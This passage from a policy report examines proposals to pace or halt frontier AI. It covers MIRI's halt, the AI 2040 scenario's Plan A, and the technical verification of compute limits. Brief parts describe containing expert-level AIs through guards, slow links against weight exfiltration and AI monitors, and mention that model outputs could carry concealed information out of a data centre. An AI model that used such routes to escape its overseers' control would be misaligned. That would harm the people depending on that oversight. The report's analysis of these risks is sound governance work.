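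Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods worked. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. That project would need voting rules, sites and arrangements for custody of the weights. The halt allows everyone to avoid discussing these, and the draft includes none of them.

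The conditions for ending the halt are suggestions outside the treaty text. MIRI says the halt exists to create time for solutions, after which it can end, and the people who judge those solutions will know more than anyone drafting a treaty now. But permanently raising the limits would require the consent of both Washington and Beijing. A government satisfied with the frozen balance of power could prolong the halt by refusing to accept that alignment was solved, and the review conference could discuss its refusal but not overrule it.

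## National programmes held to a common pace: AI 2040's Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants to delay superintelligence but would let frontier AI keep advancing in the meantime. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement called Plan A, under which American and Chinese companies would keep training their own models at a pace the two governments set together. The companies would pause for several years once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040.

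The plan is written as a year-by-year story. The two governments make their deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The AI Futures Project calls the story "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The group assumes American leaders choose well, then tries to predict what would follow, including attempts by other countries to cheat. It thinks many AI policies sound good until someone writes out in detail how they would succeed.

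In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they did, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### The terms of the deal

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, describes the bargain in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would first take joint control of new chips. They would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that the companies complied.

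Next, the governments would find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace many of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would locate 98.5% of the chips.

Owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors could inspect them. Monitoring equipment would show each government what the other's chips were doing. Alexander says this equipment needs another year or two of development. Rodriguez and Cox report estimates that it would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. In the story, the whole system is ready in 2030.

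Companies would also have to publish their AI research, including their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. The AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency. Model weights and customers' conversations would stay secret. Outside researchers could spot dangerous methods, and the public could check what values a company was training into its models. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms, since they would have to share their discoveries with competitors.

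Finally, the two governments would set a ceiling on how capable any model could be, and raise it at the same time and rate for both countries. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek could train models up to the ceiling and sell them worldwide. Because the research would be public, dozens of other companies would catch up. The United States would therefore lose its lead in models, though not necessarily in chips.

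Regulators would try to get most progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips and thieves can't copy them. Compute would therefore grow enormously. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review, quotes the scenario's American limit for 2032 as 5 billion H100-equivalents, nearly 300 times the world's present stock.

### The pause and the handover

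In the mid-2030s, both countries would stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. Models would by then match top human experts at almost every task, and huge numbers of copies would work on alignment. Their designers could not yet be sure that the models were trustworthy, so safety would depend mainly on containing them. Guards would search people leaving the data centres, and outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors.

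Alexander accepts that these measures could not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before one exists. He argues against pausing earlier or going much more slowly because the deal might collapse or a hidden project might catch up. Better chips and algorithms might also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, and inspectors could not track that many sites. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two, although Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

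Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them final control over the most dangerous decisions. Human leaders would still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse an unjustified order to launch nuclear missiles. The AIs would then begin developing superintelligence. Alexander says the story moves quickly at this point for the sake of the narrative, and that the AIs should take until 2100 if they need to.

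The pause may be hard to maintain. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that millions of expert-level AIs could not work for years without somebody producing superintelligence. A member of the AI Futures team replied that legal research would be visible to everyone and illegal research would lack chips. This answer addresses cheating by humans, but the reader was more worried that people would lose control of the AIs themselves.

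The pause would also coincide with economic upheaval. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036 or 2037, and a public dividend replaces lost wages. Politicians would have to maintain the agreement while voters adjusted to these changes.

### How many chips could stay hidden

If investigators found 98.5% of existing chips, they would miss 1.5%. In July 2026, a reader of the team's *Additional research for Plan A* cited a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project. That figure is an amount of computing power, not the share of chips missed, and its resemblance to 1.5% is a coincidence.

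The scenario's supplement on covert projects assumes that China competently diverts chips starting one year before the deal, and that the United States carries out the plan competently. The AI Futures Project is 80% confident that China could then keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 million figure is the median for such an effort, before accounting for the chance of detection.

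The table converts each estimate using the size of the world's chip stock when the deal begins, so that percentages can be compared with numbers of chips. In a discussion of the scenario, the team put that stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly twelve times its present size.

| Estimate | What it describes | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
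| 98.5% located | Existing chips that the search would miss | 3 million | 1.5% |
| 80% range | What China could divert without unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Median | The same effort, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Story branch in which China cheats | The hidden project in that version of the story | About 500,000 | 0.25% |

The 1.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range, and 1.5 million is in the middle of it. Alexander also says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were under inspection, but this doesn't follow. If China still had about a tenth of the world's compute, or 20 million H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be 7.5% of its total.

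A project of that size would be small relative to the stock expected in 2029, but it would have about as much compute as the proposed European laboratory could buy for €25 billion. The percentages would also be hard to achieve today. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips already smuggled into China make up almost 4% of the world stock, so investigators would have to trace most of them to get the missing share below 1.5%.

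### Why cheating is supposed to take a decade

The team expects a hidden project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal. If progress depended on compute alone, the project would need 30 years to do what one of those developers could do in a year. In practice it would go faster, because its researchers could read everyone else's published work and would have ideas of their own. One reader calculated that the hidden project in the story would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence a year later.

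Wear and tear would slow a covert project further, since it could not easily replace worn-out chips once both governments controlled the factories. But a single large improvement in algorithms could save it many years. The team gives such a project about a 10% chance of building AI that matches top experts before 2040 while remaining undetected. That estimate is uncertain, and the team says its members had different intuitions about it.

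The scenario concludes that cheating would not be worth the trouble. A reader on the group's blog objected that China would gain by slowing the United States down, even if China's secret project failed. The objection has some force because China is behind. But the deal would also slow most of China's own work, and if the deal collapsed, American companies would still have far more chips than their Chinese rivals.

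### Data centres as hostages

Kokotajlo worries that an agreement might make a later race faster, since the world would keep building data centres while the agreement lasted. If the agreement fails, he wants both countries to return to roughly where they were before it, which would mean getting rid of the data centres built under it.

The scenario calls its solution mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's data centres would be within easy reach of the other's bombs, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Each side might also hold kill switches for the other's new compute, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A government that broke the agreement in order to race for superintelligence would expect to lose much of the hardware it needed.

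This deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, which works best when each side's weapons can survive a first strike, because these data centres are meant to be easy to destroy. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the arrangement could invite a first strike, sabotage or seizure, or lead to rapid destruction after a false alarm. Seizure looks especially tempting in Mongolia, which borders China. If Chinese troops could capture American data centres there intact, China would gain the chips and deprive the United States of them, so the owner would also need a kill switch.

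Carrying out the threat to destroy the data centres could also shut down hospitals and food deliveries in both countries, because by the mid-2030s the data centres would be doing much of the work that people used to do. Leaders would therefore have a strong reason to keep the agreement, but they might overlook small violations because the only punishment would be so extreme.

The choice of host countries has practical problems. One reader roughly estimated that Mongolia's whole electricity system has a capacity of about two gigawatts, while a single recent Anthropic training run used about one. The team replied that AI on this scale would need new power stations wherever it was built. The political objections may be harder to resolve. Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is "a soft target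 for the US". Friedman complains that the plan treats both hosts as convenient locations.

Even complete destruction would not restore the world of 2029. Everyone would still know the published research, and the chip factories would be larger unless someone destroyed them too. China would also have more to fear from a return to the old balance, in which the United States had several times as much compute.

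### If the deal decays

The AI Futures Project accepts that the agreement might not last. Its supplement *Deal Decline* estimates the probability of a breakdown, and a member of the team gave the deal around a 50% chance of dissolving or becoming much weaker by 2040. Alexander compares the deal to nuclear agreements. The American and Russian START treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

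A 50% chance of failure over ten years is equivalent to about 7% a year, and at that rate a 25-year agreement would have only about an 18% chance of surviving. This is the group's main reason for preferring a decade of managed progress to the much longer halt that MIRI wants. However, the risk might fall over time. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that cheating will become harder if researchers develop reliable lie detectors, which happens in 2037 in its scenario.

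The deal could also erode without anyone formally leaving it. One reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI more pleasant to use and also seem a little smarter. American regulators, busy with complaints about bias and environmental harm, take months to investigate, and by then several competitors have copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement, so the companies keep it. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half through such a deal.

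*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that a badly run slowdown could be worse than no slowdown. It could use up the political will for a better one, waste the leading country's head start and leave more compute for the race that followed.

*Plan A by AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other American strategies. Under Plan B, the United States would sabotage rival projects to gain time. Under Plan C, it would use its own lead for safety work, and under Plan D it would race to superintelligence. Plan S is a shutdown in which all major countries would ban AI research and treat it as taboo, like human cloning. In the scenario, this is expected to slow progress at least tenfold, though probably not without intrusive surveillance.

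Kokotajlo's group concedes that Plan S might be better than Plan A. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S because he expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But according to Mowshowitz, Soares thinks Plan A might produce evidence that would scare leaders into choosing a shutdown.

### Too much compute, and too little secrecy

The most serious criticism of Plan A is that it would build up the computing power for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it. The scenario's 2032 limit on American AI computing power is 25 times the world's total at the start of 2029. If the deal broke down then, American companies could do in about two weeks a computation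 that all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2029 would have needed a year to do.

Kokotajlo accepts that the danger is real, and his answer is mutually assured compute destruction. *Plan A by AI 2040* also argues that the outcome may depend more on how well people understand alignment than on how fast AI improves. A deal that failed in 2038 would at least have allowed years of safety research. If it failed in 2032, the world would face most of the extra danger with little of the extra knowledge, unless both sides actually destroyed the new data centres.

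Governments could avoid much of this problem by limiting compute and putting less effort into controlling algorithms. The rules would be easier to enforce because chips and factories are physical objects. A member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong and helped produce the scenario, calls this "Plan A*" and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. The AI Futures Project considers it one of about five plans that can compete with its own.

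A more drastic version would dismantle the chip supply chain. The reader who suggested it thought a new race would then take 10 to 20 years to start. The team replied that a hidden stock matters more when there are fewer lawful chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world with billions of them, but might win in a world with almost none. The reader answered that the hidden chips would probably break within about five years. Limiting compute would also mean giving up much of the wealth that is supposed to keep voters and governments committed to Plan A.

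Publishing research helps covert projects, however strictly compute is limited. The team replies that algorithms leak anyway, and that publication gives companies less reason to look for new ones. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. And if someone published a method that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware, nobody could withdraw it.

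One critic would instead restrict AI research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials working in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. This would make it harder for terrorists and small companies to learn about dangerous methods. But another reader pointed out that both superpowers would know these methods and could use them in secret. The restriction would therefore help least against cheating by these two governments, which the deal most needs to restrain.

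### Rule by two

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others could check that it did, without a world regulator. The United States and China would decide together how quickly to raise the ceiling, so neither could rule alone. Alexander describes the remaining countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

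The scenario offers much less detail on what happens when the two governments disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it only half of a deal, because it explains how everyone would see what everyone else was doing but includes no decision procedures. The default would determine which government set the pace. It would be the more cautious one if the ceiling stayed put until both agreed to raise it, and the more impatient one if the ceiling rose on a fixed schedule until both agreed to stop.

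Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side staying in constant contact and adjusting the plan as they go, instead of the two governments only signing a treaty. Because AI changes so quickly, this could work better than a fixed treaty. But such alliances tend to be short, and it is hard for outsiders to hold officials to account when they improvise in private.

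Other countries would have reason to object to this "G2", because they would have no real vote on the ceiling or on the handover in 2040, which might be the most important decision any government ever made. Plan A softens this problem by letting companies in many countries reach the frontier, so the two superpowers would not own the only advanced models. But a Brazilian company with an excellent model would still have to stop at the ceiling Washington and Beijing set. Requiring wider consent only for the handover would give other countries a say where it matters most, without slowing routine decisions.

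Even between the two superpowers, an equal ceiling on model capability could leave power unequal, because the country with more chips could run more copies of its models. At the present ratio of chips, the United States would have about seven AI workers for every Chinese one. Alexander thinks China would accept the deal because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. Mowshowitz cites a critic, Yishan, who thinks Beijing might accept equality but not a deal that made American superiority permanent.

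A fairer deal would also have to divide future chips and robots. In the scenario, both countries limit growth in their production of each to fourfold a year. Limits based on present stocks would favour the United States in chips and China in robots, while limits per person would do the reverse. The two countries could trade concessions, but *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this division to be the hardest part of the negotiations and would leave robots out of the initial agreement.

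Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should act before it has a deal. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he wants it to regulate its own companies first, for example by requiring them to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research, and then invite China to do the same. He argues that China would slow down too, because its developers rely heavily on American advances. The United States would take the first risk, which neither side was willing to do in 1946, but it could reverse a domestic rule far more easily than recover a bomb design or a destroyed data centre.

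## Whether each side could detect cheating by the other

Under Plan A, each government would need to verify that the other was keeping to the common ceiling. Inspectors would have to confirm that each country's declared data centres are doing what their owners say and that it has no large undeclared ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides these tasks further. The owner of a declared data centre might lie about a job, leave one out, or honestly report one that breaks the rules. A state might also hide a whole cluster of chips. A cheat would choose whichever of these was hardest to detect, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites would be of little use if a rival could hide a large one.

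In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate allows for rapid improvement in algorithms, training spread over many small sites, and secret military uses of AI. However, they expect rules on AI in weapons to remain hard to verify.

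### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, any one of which could in principle detect every kind of cheating if fully developed.

| Layer | What it measures | What it could reveal | How it protects secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data a chip runs | Which model the chip trained or ran, and how | The chip signs a certificate and keeps the data encrypted | Present in some chips, but probably not secure against a government |
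| Network taps | Data passing between chips or in and out of a site | Traffic that does not fit the declared jobs | Inspectors receive only short fingerprints of the data | Designs and early pilots |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals | More computing than the declared jobs need | The readings say little about content | Simple devices, but unfinished methods for interpreting them |
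| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Any violation that staff know about | Staff may report only on agreed subjects | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Inconsistent stories | Questions stay within an agreed list | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, satellite images | Hidden sites, and attempts to defeat the other checks | None, since it is spying | Already operating |

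The layers also support one another. A state would need engineers to tamper with its chips, and any of them might reveal it.

The more people work on a covert AI project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94% with 287 people and 26% with 30. Real colleagues would not act independently, because a government would choose loyal people for a covert project and watch them closely. AI is also taking over more of the work, so future projects may need fewer people who could report them.

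Interviews might work better with reliable lie detectors, which don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies don't need permission to investigate, and they have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency about violations. Countries with weaker agencies could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to catch the other cheating.

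### Checking a training run without seeing it

One of the main methods for declared sites uses hashes, which are short strings of digits computed from files. Any change to a file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a secret record today and prove later that the record has not changed.

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could repeat random parts of a training run. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026, extends the idea to everything a data centre does. For a training run, the method would work roughly like this:

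1. The developer regularly saves the model's weights during training, together with the data, code and settings used since the last save. The stretch between two saves is a segment.
2. As the run proceeds, the developer sends the inspectors a hash of each segment's record. It keeps the records themselves.
3. The inspectors choose some segments at random. The developer can no longer alter those records, because they would not match the hashes.
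4. The developer loads the chosen records into secure computers at its own site. The computers check the records against the hashes, then repeat the training from the first save to see whether it leads to the second.
5. Only the result leaves the room. If everything matches, the inspectors learn that and nothing else.

Inspectors need surprisingly few checks. Suppose the developer has falsified 1% of the segments. Each random check has a 99% chance of missing them, so the chance that 300 checks catch at least one is

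1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a stricter example, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports 0.1% of the records. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes three checks divided by the falsified share.

These odds do not depend on the length of the run, so shorter segments greatly reduce the computing needed for checks. A run of 10^27 FLOP would last 290 days on 100,000 H100s. With hour-long segments, 1,000 inspection chips would need almost three and a half years to repeat 300 of them. With one-minute segments, the same chips would need three weeks, but the developer would have to store 60 times as many copies of the weights.

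The number of checks needed depends on the compute limit being enforced. Falsifying 1% of a 10^27 FLOP run would free 10^25 FLOP for something else, which is ten times the limit in MIRI's treaty but a hundredth of the limit in MacAskill's proposal. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's limit would have to detect falsification of as little as 0.1% of the run, which would take about ten times as many checks as detecting 1%.

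The arithmetic assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching the 1% cheat. Chips can also give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance. DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's calculations exactly repeatable, which should help. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might fabricate a convincing record of training that never took place, and that inspectors would need further tests to rule this out.

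Random checks also miss jobs for which the developer supplied no record. To find those, inspectors would compare the declared work with what the site could have done. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. If the declared jobs add up to 8 × 10^25, the missing fifth might be a hidden job or just poor engineering. Power meters help to distinguish the two, since idle chips draw less electricity. But a 10% error in the estimate from the meters would equal the work of 10,000 chips. Network taps could provide further evidence by detecting data that none of the declared jobs explains.

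### Equipment that neither side has to trust

Each government would suspect any monitoring equipment the other had built. The United States might use a tap it built for a Chinese data centre to steal secrets, and China might rig a tap it built itself to send false data.

One solution is to build the checks into the AI chips. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. Some also offer confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

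These features were designed for ordinary customers, and a government that owned the chips would be a much stronger attacker. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after they have made the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has the equivalent of more than four times that many.

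*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes placing a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. It would monitor the data going in and out of the chip, so nobody would have to trust the chip. The goal was a design that could be deployed by 2027. The processor could also block work that broke the rules. Baker and colleagues warn that an adversary might abuse such a power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

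A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to China. If the chip stopped replying, that could at least show that something was wrong. The method would not show what the chip was computing, and older chips without the feature would need other checks.

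Cankaya thinks rivals should largely give up on building complex chips that both can trust. A factory can alter a chip in ways that are hard to see even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Cankaya and colleagues propose an alternative that uses splitters made of fused glass, which both governments can inspect. Data enter and leave a data centre as light in optical fibres, and a splitter can copy that light without any electronics. The splitters would be part of a gateway between the data centre and the outside world that would compute hashes of everything passing through. The inspectors would receive the hashes, and the owner would receive an identical copy of that signal to confirm that nothing else had left. In the inspection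 room, each government would use its own computer to repeat the chosen jobs, and no result would come out until the two computers' outputs matched.

Cankaya thinks the system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s, 1% would be about $30 million. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested one on real hardware.

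The gateway would mainly catch attempts to take results out of the building. It would not directly stop hidden work inside, and it depends on guards being able to rule out every other connection. Cankaya and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's ordinary outputs might carry concealed information, which they consider the largest remaining leak in their design.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

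Taps and sensors can't monitor a building that inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as violations require less compute.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The main clue is the cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. A smaller data centre looks like a hotel or a supermarket from above. In one test, a computer program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten would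 not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, MacAskill's limit, but less than three days for one of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce MacAskill's limit but very little to enforce MIRI's. Even under MacAskill's limit, inspectors would have to consider that ten such clusters working together might finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

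Tracking AI chips is a more promising way to detect cheating than searching for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about that much electricity. But so few companies make AI chips and their essential parts that inspectors could follow every new chip to a declared site, as MIRI's proposed treaty would require. If the tracking worked, no new chips could be added to a hidden stock, so inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

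That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings for only 15%, though it looked just for large ones. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s and worked as one cluster, they could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a month, but they are probably scattered among many owners.

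The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and estimates that a search would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. Governments could certainly do better than Epoch AI, because they can demand sales records and question the companies. But owners might not declare their data centres, and a state planning to cheat would leave out the ones that mattered.

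### What engineers have built so far

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that gathering intelligence from human sources would take less than a year to prepare, and several other measures one to two years. Harack and colleagues' five-year figure is for verifying data centre rules as a whole. Many individual measures could therefore be ready well before anyone had combined them into a system that a rival government would trust.

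Several groups began building parts of such a system in 2025 and 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is creating a pilot with network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It has also tested a way to prove that a computer's memory has been emptied, so that no undeclared model remains there. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a GB200 unit, mostly because disks are slow. A daily wipe would therefore leave no time for other work unless it skipped the disks, which would cut the estimated time to 43 minutes.

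Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a larger trial at a government-funded research institute. Over 18 months, the company will equip two servers, which hold 16 H100s in total, to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will then try to defeat the equipment, using a test plan that Lucid Computing can't review in advance. The results will be public even if the equipment fails. Lucid Computing says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that scaling it up to a cluster of 100,000 chips, more than 6,000 times as many, is an unsolved problem.

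Lucid Computing also reports Amodo's assessment of the whole field, which is that the mathematical methods have advanced well but the work needed to turn them into a usable system has not. Amodo rates physical security, the secure installation of taps and the protection of the inspectors' computers as "not on track". Nobody had started testing the repeated-calculation method by trying to break it.

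Lack of money is part of the problem. Baker and colleagues found that funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on hardware guarantees, about the price of 140 H100s. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. The United States and China could pay for a full programme many times over, so progress is slow more because of priorities than technical limits.

Researchers also disagree about how much inspectors need to see. Cankaya wants a record detailed enough to identify every job, because a total in FLOP would not show whether a company was using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Baker and colleagues think rougher methods might be adequate at first, while a dangerous project still needs a lot of compute. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about signal strength and mass production for taps inside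 a cluster, and suggests starting with demonstrations on finished models instead of training. Rougher methods are probably enough to enforce a high limit on training runs, but they would not be enough for Plan A's ceiling on capability, because inspectors would have to examine the models themselves.

### Secrets, exemptions and false alarms

Checks strict enough to catch a covert project could also expose a company's training methods or a military's plans. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

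The methods above reduce the conflict considerably, because a computer can examine a secret record and release only "pass" or "fail". Human inspectors are more flexible and can follow up a suspicion, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might eventually do this work, since their memories could be wiped afterwards. Each government would then have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI. Harack and colleagues propose running the confidential tests in a data centre that both sides have inspected, and they consider placing it in a neutral country.

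Even a list of data centres is sensitive, since it could be used as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Checking what a military data centre is used for is harder, because a government could hardly let its main rival see which war plans a model had been working on.

Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. Governments would still want some chips for secret work. Exempting 1% of American compute would cover about 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in eight months. A much smaller exemption might be tolerable if both sides received the same number of chips and inspectors could count them without learning what they were used for.

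False alarms are another difficulty. Cankaya expects the inspection system to screen millions of jobs a day. Even if only one legitimate job in a million failed the screening by accident, inspectors would face several alarms daily. Treating each one as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but if both sides got used to ignoring them, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a fault. The two governments would have to agree in advance on how to conduct and end an investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then inspecting more closely and, if necessary, temporarily halting work at the site.

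Friedman objects that such a system always requires some trust. Each side would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the inspectors, and whoever settled disputes, and believe that the other side was not using inspections to spy. He is right, but the nuclear powers have the same problem and have still found inspections useful. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of them.

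### What each design would need

The designs for shared control differ in what inspectors would have to check, both at declared sites and elsewhere.

| Design | Checks at declared sites | Checks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| International ownership of all large data centres | Light, because the authority's own staff run them | Chip tracking from the factory, and searches for unlicensed clusters |
| Joint laboratory or consortium | Members' staff can see the work; custody of the weights needs separate protection | Checks for rival projects, including in ordinary commercial data centres |
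| Inspection agency | Audits of large training runs and of safety tests | A chip registry, and help from national intelligence agencies |
| Low cap on training, as in MIRI's treaty | Proof that no job exceeds the cap | The strictest search, down to very small clusters, plus checks on research |
| National programmes at a common pace | The most detailed, covering how models are trained, what they can do and how companies use them | A search for any covert project large enough to catch up |

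Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources could be verified today. Members of a joint institution can put their own people inside it, so each can see what happens to the chips it has contributed. Parallel national programmes, by contrast, would need several years of engineering before they could offer similar assurance.

But that advantage covers only the pooled chips. Most of the world's AI compute would probably remain outside OpenSeek, the laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, and Beijing would want to know whether an American company was using some of it to train a better model. The members of a consortium like MAGIC would have to enforce their ban on everyone else. Even partners who trusted one another completely inside a joint laboratory would therefore still need chip records and inspections of commercial data centres.

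## Why a state might cheat, and what could deter it

Chip records and inspections help detect cheating. Whether they would deter a government depends on what it hopes to gain from a covert project and what it would lose if other governments found out.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two states have agreed to limit frontier AI, and one of them considers breaking out in secret. A simple model of its choice needs four numbers:

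- V, the value to it of keeping the agreement
- B, the value of a secret breakout that succeeds
- P, its payoff if the other side catches it in time to stop the project
- q, the chance that this happens

Cheating pays when

(1 − q) × B + q × P > V

Only the relative sizes of the values matter. If V is 40, B is 100 and P is −20, then cheating with a 50% chance of being caught is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40, the same as keeping the agreement. Inspectors must therefore catch at least half of all attempts to deter cheating. If success were worth 1,000, because the winner could dictate to everyone else, they would have to catch about 94%. The table shows how far a better deal or a harsher penalty would lower these figures.

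| Change to the deal | q needed if B = 100 | q needed if B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (V = 40, P = −20) | 50% | 94% |
| More valuable deal (V = 70) | 25% | 91% |
| Harsher penalty (P = −100) | 30% | 87% |
| Extreme penalty (P = −1,000) | 5% | 48% |

Ordinary rewards and penalties work well against a modest prize but hardly affect a state that expects to win everything.

A slower breakout also gives inspectors more chances. If they have a 10% chance each year of finding a hidden project, they will catch 27% of projects that take three years and 65% of those that take ten.

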